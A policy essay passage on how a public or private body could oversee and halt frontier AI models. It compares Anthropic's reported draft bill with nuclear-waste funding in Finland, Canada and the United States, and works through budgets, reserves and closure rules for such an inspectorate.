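Advance approval is more practical for AI than for finance. The SEC could not realistically approve every step FINRA takes, but a body that oversaw half a dozen frontier developers might make only a few dozen decisions a year, and an agency could review each within two or three days. The agency would need its own specialists, though. Without them, it would approve whatever the private body sent, and a court might conclude that the agency was not really supervising that body.

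With that approval, the agency could turn the private body's finding into an order, and a developer that ignored the order would face a federal court instead of a trade association's disapproval.

### Making the body public

A legislature can avoid the problem of private delegation by creating a statutory corporation that belongs to the government. Congress did something close to this after the Enron scandal, when it set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board is formally a nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members and the courts treat it as part of the government. It can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies.

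Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a company limited by guarantee, the legal form DeepMind's founders wanted. Parliament gave it statutory powers, and a financial firm that trades without its authorisation commits a crime. The Treasury appoints most of its board, and the firms it regulates fund it.

An American public body has to accept political control in return for its power. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected the accounting board's members from dismissal, because two layers of protection left the president too little control over them. A private inspectorate like INPO can keep its leaders even if the president disapproves of them. A public AI corporation with the power to halt a model would answer to the president, directly or through an agency, and the current president has called warnings about AI a hoax.

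### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft federal law, and the company confirmed it the same day. The draft combines private evaluators, a supervising agency and a court. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a halt would work like this:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers may pay them, but not according to the result.
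2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill tells the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. If the department agrees, it can ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. A judge decides. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

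This design should survive the challenges that the racing authority and FINRA have faced, because the evaluators only report what they find. A developer that defied the judge would be in contempt of court and could face fines that grew every day.

It also protects developers from sudden orders like the one that froze Anthropic's models in June. The company has an interest in preventing a repeat, and the public has some interest too, because a government that can stop a model without giving evidence may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

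Critics say the thresholds would make the government act too late or not at all. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud committed with AI is not on the list of dangers. Its claim that the government could not regulate such a model is overstated, because the draft also requires testing, safety frameworks and incident reports. But the power to block would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

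The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem than the numbers. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 3% chance of causing 10,000 deaths over the next year. The expected number of deaths would be 300, six times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent. If evaluators had to wait until they could show an attack was near, the developer might have little time left to prevent it. Other laws use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide what developers must plan for or report, but these figures are less suitable for deciding when the government may step in.

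Going to court need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day when the evidence justifies it. Congress could still require a judge's approval but lower the standard of evidence for a short suspension and require stronger evidence for a long one. The evaluator also needs a deadline, because the 72-hour limit starts only when the evaluator finishes, which might be months later.

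Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill that two members of the U.S. House introduced in the summer. The *FRONTIER Act* defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could cover a dangerous model well before a disaster was close. It would be harder to apply, though, because a judge or official would have to weigh benefits such as medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death.

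Anthropic has also reportedly resisted a stronger power in the Senate. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarises a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. Amodei's essay of 30 November is hard to reconcile with that objection, because the regulator he proposed could act much earlier than the October draft would allow. Members of Congress could reasonably ask which version his company's lobbyists now support.

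Anthropic's draft bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Illinois could lose its compulsory audits before the first one takes place. A single national audit would be cheaper for developers and could be better, but only if the federal duties last. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, finds the same risk in that bill. If a court struck down the bill's federal transparency rules, its ban on state rules could remain in force, leaving developers with neither federal nor state rules to follow. The commentary proposes adding one sentence to make the ban depend on the federal duties.

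## Paying for containment over decades

A statute can give a body power over developers, but the body also needs money to pay its staff long after the concern that led to its creation has faded. Nuclear waste provides the longest record of funding this kind of work. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years and earns nothing for the people who look after it. Finland and Canada gave the job to organisations that belong to the waste producers. The US federal government took on the job itself and collected tens of billions of dollars for it, but still has no repository for the fuel from commercial reactors.

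### Finland's repository

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 makes the producers of nuclear waste responsible for it. In 1994 parliament banned exports and imports of spent fuel. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* explains that the ban led the power company Fortum to join a disposal project that its competitor TVO had already started, and that the project became a separate company, Posiva. TVO owns 60% of Posiva and Fortum owns 40%, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026).

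In 1999 Posiva chose a site at Olkiluoto, where TVO already ran reactors. The municipality of Eurajoki could have vetoed the choice but approved it, and parliament ratified the government's decision in 2001. Posiva then dug down more than 400 metres to check that the rock was as good as it had looked from the surface.

Posiva applied for a licence to operate Finland's used fuel repository at the end of 2021. The government could grant one only if STUK, the radiation regulator, gave a favourable opinion. That opinion was due by the end of 2023 but came in August 2026. STUK explained in *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* that Posiva had switched to a different clay for one of the barriers around the waste and still had to show how the new clay would perform over tens of thousands of years. The government granted the licence in October, but Posiva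 may not start until STUK has inspected the plant (World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026)). STUK is probably fairly independent, since it was willing to delay a national showpiece for more than two and a half years over a safety question.

The money is in a state fund outside the government's budget. Producers pay into it in case the state ever has to take over the work (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2024). The ministry (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2026) valued the fund at about €3.0 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover the estimated cost of managing all the waste produced so far. The state would therefore, in principle, have the money to complete the work if the producers went bankrupt.

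The fund's lending is less reassuring, because roughly half the fund consists of loans to the companies whose failure it insures against. Producers and their shareholders may borrow back up to 60% of a producer's share if they provide security. Fortum's parent company has borrowed the full 60% and TVO about half. Fortum needed emergency credit from the Finnish state during the 2022 energy crisis. The security should protect the fund, but anyone setting up a similar fund would be safer lending to other borrowers.

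### Canada's long search for a host

Canada's Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 made the electricity companies that produce nuclear waste set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) and pay into trust funds for the waste's eventual disposal. In 2010, after studying disposal methods, the NWMO invited communities to volunteer to host the site, and more than twenty did. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, between the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation.

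The repository would hold about 5.9 million bundles of fuel and operate for about 160 years, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026). Sarah Law's CBC report *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (2026) puts the cost at C$26 billion. The NWMO is also spending C$50 million on a centre of expertise in Ignace, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026). Payments like this are reasonable compensation for hosting other people's waste, but they make it harder to tell whether a town accepts the project because it thinks the project is safe or because it needs the money.

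Consent to the project is also incomplete. We the Nuclear Free North's *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026), a statement by opponents, notes that the chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which represents First Nations across the region, voted unanimously against the project weeks before the NWMO chose the site. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation is running its own approval process and could still refuse.

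The federal government may now list the repository as a project of national interest, which would speed up its permits. Opponents fear that officials would then consider only how to build it, not whether to. It would be odd to make refusal harder after spending about fourteen years looking for a willing host.

### How the United States collected the money and built nothing

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, American utilities paid the Energy Department a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. In return, the department had to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It missed the deadline and has taken almost no spent fuel since.

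In 1987 Congress told the department to study a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. The law let Nevada's governor object, and in 2002 he did, but Congress overrode him by a simple majority. Nevada kept fighting. The department applied for a licence in 2008, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application two years later, and Congress stopped paying for the work. OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* cites a GAO finding that the department gave no technical or safety reason for ending the project. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never finished deciding whether the site was safe.

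The department couldn't spend the fund without a new vote in Congress each year, so its size did not help. The fees reduced the federal deficit as they came in, while spending on a repository had to compete with every other programme under annual limits. Congress therefore had a mild incentive to keep collecting the money and leave it unspent. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the department could not keep charging utilities for disposal without a proper estimate of what disposal would cost, and the department set the fee to zero in May 2014.

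By then the department had collected most of the money. A Fox News opinion article, *America can't duck and cover from Washington's nuclear waste disposal failure*, puts the total at more than $65 billion, including interest. The department spent $11.5 billion, and the article says that over $50 billion is left. Another commentary, POWER's *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, puts the balance at more than $47 billion. The fund has no project to pay for, and the commentary warns that the government may spend it on extracting reusable material from old fuel.

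The utilities have sued the government for the cost of storing fuel that it promised to remove. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a $145 million award to the owners of three closed plants (Goldberg (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*). The blog post *The $12.2 Billion Nuclear Waste Bill* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives a running total that fits earlier official figures. The Fox News article cites an audit for the Energy Department's inspector general that puts the liability at $44.5 billion. The payments come from a permanent federal account for court judgments, so the department's failure to remove the fuel doesn't reduce its own budget.

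In July 2026 the department announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for sites to accept nuclear waste. It had received 28 applications from 26 states, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *'Yucca Mountain is dead'*. It is an improvement that the states volunteered this time. But the sites may also include fuel factories, reactors and data centres, and a governor who wants those may be less keen on permanently burying other states' spent fuel.

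| | Finland | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Nuclear Energy Act, 1987 | Nuclear Fuel Waste Act, 2002 | Nuclear Waste Policy Act, 1982 |
| Who does the work | Posiva, which two producers own | NWMO, which the producers set up | Energy Department |
| Payment | Producers' fees, set to cover estimated costs | Producers' payments into trust funds | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour until 2014 |
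| Money | About €3.0 billion in the fund | Project cost about C$26 billion | $47 billion or more in the fund |
| Site consent | Municipality approved; it had a veto | Volunteers, with one nation's approval still to come | Congress overrode Nevada; five states now volunteering |
| Status in December 2026 | Licensed, not yet operating | Under federal assessment | No repository |

### What separated them

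Ownership by the producers probably matters less than local consent. The same Energy Department has buried military waste in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, since 1999, so a federal department can open a repository. Carlsbad's leaders wanted the jobs and lobbied for it. Finland and Canada also sought local consent, while the Yucca Mountain plan went ahead without it.

It also matters who pays for delay. Finnish producers remain responsible for their fuel until Posiva has closed the repository, so they have a reason to finish. American utilities hold fuel they don't want, but the courts make taxpayers compensate them. The Fox News article concludes that the federal government should never have taken on the job of disposing of the fuel. Finland's experience partly supports this, but its companies have a legal duty, compulsory payments and a strict regulator. They would probably have done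 much less without them.

In 2012 a federal commission recommended creating a new organisation to deal only with nuclear waste. The organisation would have proper access to the fund and use sites whose communities had agreed. The commission thought that a department with many other duties, under leaders who change with every president, was badly suited to a task lasting a century. Congress has not created the organisation.

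The comparison with nuclear waste has limits. Finland has five reactors and plans to bury 6,500 tonnes of fuel, while the United States has more than 95,000 tonnes (Patteson (2026), in *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). Posiva has not buried any fuel yet, and Canada has not licensed a site. Producers of nuclear waste want to get rid of it, and its radioactivity falls every year, whereas AI developers want more capable models, each of which may be more dangerous than the last. An AI body would benefit from money that nobody can divert, but it would have to act against the wishes of those who pay for it far more often than Posiva does.

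### Who should pay an AI body

Besides who pays, a founder should consider how easily a payer could threaten to withhold money, and what happens to the income when the hazard grows.

| Source | How easily a payer can threaten it | Income when the hazard grows |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Hard if a law requires payment, though a few large payers can lobby together | Usually rises with sales, but falls if the body stops a profitable model |
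| Fee per evaluation | Easy if the developer can choose another tester | Rises with the number of tests, and stops during a pause |
| Insurance premiums | Easy unless the law requires cover | Rises after accidents, until insurers withdraw |
| Endowment | Very hard once the donor has handed over the money | Depends on investments |
| Taxes | Hard for a developer, easy for a government | No automatic link |

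A fee per evaluation is the weakest choice for a main source of funding. It suits a testing firm with several clients, but an inspectorate that depends on such fees would lose its income during a long pause, when someone still has to check that developers have paused. Insurance could also fail as a source of funding where the work is most dangerous, because insurers may refuse to cover it at any price.

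An endowment gives the body the most independence but needs a great deal of capital. If the body spends 4% of it a year, every $100 million of annual budget requires $2.5 billion. Many of the people rich enough to give that much made their money from AI, and might give shares in the companies it inspects. The body should sell those shares at once. Otherwise a finding that lowered a developer's share price would also cut the inspectors' budget.

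Funding the body from taxes avoids dependence on developers but makes its income depend on each year's budget. A statutory levy is better for a national inspectorate, provided the money goes directly to the inspectorate. The American waste fee was also a statutory levy, and it failed because Congress kept control of the spending.

A levy on sales would give the body a financial interest in the industry's growth, like the Swedish towns' interest in drinking but smaller. INPO avoids this by charging utilities for each reactor. An AI body could base part of its charge on the computing used in training, which would also cover developers that build powerful models for internal use and sell little. But better training methods need less computing, so that part of the charge would shrink as models improved.

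The simplest solution is to fix the budget first and then divide it among the developers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sets its fees in roughly this way. Each developer's share would depend on its sales or how much computing it uses, and a bad year for the industry would raise the rate without changing the budget.

### A worked budget

Suppose a national body employs 500 specialists to inspect frontier developers. One rough guide to their cost is FINRA, whose revenue last year was about $450,000 per employee. AI specialists are more expensive, so this budget assumes $600,000 per specialist per year, including pay, offices, security and support staff.

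| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 specialists | Assumed full cost of $600,000 each | $300 million |
| 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 | Number assumed; 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, from Scher and colleagues; assumed life of four years | $78 million |
| Electricity, buildings and networks | Assumed to cost as much as the chips | $78 million |
| Payments into a reserve | Assumed to be 10% of the items above | $46 million |
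| **Total** | | **$502 million** |

Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $67.8 billion a year. If OpenAI earned the same, the two companies would have combined annual revenue of $135.7 billion, and a levy raising $502 million would take 0.37% of it. Anthropic's share would be about $251 million, or roughly a day and a third of its revenue. This calculation leaves out Google, Meta and xAI because their income from AI is hard to separate from their other income.

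Britain's AI Security Institute put its own funding at £66 million a year in 2025, though the figure may have changed since. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, so the body in this example would cost nearly six times as much. The institute can also use public supercomputers, so it has more resources than its budget suggests.

The pay assumption is the least reliable, because frontier developers offer some researchers many times $600,000. This table shows what happens if each specialist costs $1.5 million, and what happens to all three budgets if developers' revenue halves.

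| Budget | Yearly cost | Levy at assumed revenue | Levy if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | $502 million | 0.37% | 0.74% |
| Specialists at $1.5 million each | $997 million | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| Same size as Britain's institute | $86 million | 0.06% | 0.13% |

Even in the most expensive case, the levy is under 1.5% of revenue, so developers may object to it but can't plausibly claim that it would ruin them.

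A fixed rate would be much riskier for the body than for the companies. If revenue halved and the rate stayed at 0.37%, the levy would bring in $251 million, less than the cost of the specialists alone. Revenue might halve because of a price war, while the models kept getting more capable, or because the body had ordered a pause. In either case, the body would be losing staff when its inspectors had the most to do.

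### Reserves

A reserve lets the body keep working through such a year. In the main example, two years of running costs, excluding payments into the reserve, come to about $912 million. Saving that much at $46 million a year would take two decades, so developers should pay most of it at the start. A one-off charge of 0.67% of a year's revenue would be enough. The reserve would then cover the shortfall from a halving of revenue for more than four years, even if legislators refused to raise the rate.

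An independent body should hold the reserve. Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which pays to dismantle old power stations, belongs to a separate trust. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025), it has about £20.7 billion, of which around £16 billion is on deposit with the government. American waste fees also ended up with the government, but the British fund has already paid out £2.4 billion for its intended purpose. Keeping the money with a treasury seems acceptable as long as the treasury has no say in whether it is returned.

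The body also needs a smaller reserve that it can use only to pay for an orderly closure. Otherwise, an organisation in trouble will spend its last money trying to survive.

### Secrets and successors

If an AI inspectorate closed, it would still hold secret tests, reports of unrepaired security flaws and perhaps copies of unreleased models, which could be worth a lot to someone who wanted to misuse them. Bankruptcy courts try to raise money for creditors, and in 2025 one approved the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe together with the data of millions of customers. The buyer promised to respect the company's privacy policy, but an inspectorate shouldn't depend on its buyer making a similar promise.

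It would be safer for the body never to own the most dangerous material. It could test models on developers' computers where possible, and hold any necessary copies under a contract that prevents creditors from claiming them. The charter should say what happens to each kind of material if the body closes. Copies of models can be destroyed, since the developer still has the original. Reports of unrepaired flaws should go to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the secret tests should go to whoever takes over the inspections.

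The successor has to agree to the role beforehand. The Finnish state will take responsibility for the fuel when Posiva closes the repository, which it expects to do in the 2120s, and the licence requires Posiva to keep the essential records in a form the state can use. An AI body might fail with only a few weeks' warning, so its successor should receive updated records every few months and practise taking over. The successor also needs staff with the right security clearances and the legal power to continue an inspection. It should never be another developer, however capable that developer's engineers are.

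### Review and closure

Posiva must give STUK an updated safety case within ten years of receiving its licence. Ten years is reasonable for a repository that relies on rock and copper, but far too long for AI, where the tests may need changing every few months and the body's powers perhaps every two or three years. The law changes even in a slow field, and Finland is now replacing all of its 1987 Nuclear Energy Act, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government Decree on Nuclear Facilities* (2026).

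Neither the body's staff nor the developers should choose the reviewers, who should be able to narrow the body's powers as well as extend them. If nobody acts on a review, a law that expires automatically would let opponents end containment by delaying a vote, while a permanent law would let the body carry on after it has stopped being useful. As a compromise, the body could keep its existing powers but take on no new ones until legislators vote on the review, which would give both its supporters and its critics a reason to hold the vote.

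Judging when an AI hazard has passed is much harder than judging when a repository is full, which Posiva can do by counting its 3,300 or so canisters. An AI body could close one programme at a time, for example when no new model had failed a particular test for five years and independent testers agreed that the test still measured something dangerous. Their agreement would matter because passing an obsolete test would not show that the hazard had passed.

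The body should also admit when containment has failed. If anyone can download a model with the ability the body was set up to restrict, inspecting three large developers for that ability achieves very little, and the money would be better spent on defences such as vaccines or software repairs. Staff will find this hard to accept because it means their work has failed and they may lose their jobs. An outside reviewer should therefore decide whether containment has failed, and the charter should guarantee a year's pay to staff who lose their jobs.

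Finally, the charter should specify who gets any leftover money. Returning it to the developers gives them a reason to want an early closure, and letting the body keep it for new projects gives its managers a reason not to finish. Finland returns surpluses to the producers and relies on its regulator, STUK, to stop them from skimping on safety. An AI body without such a regulator would do better to promise the money to a named cause that neither the developers nor the body controls.
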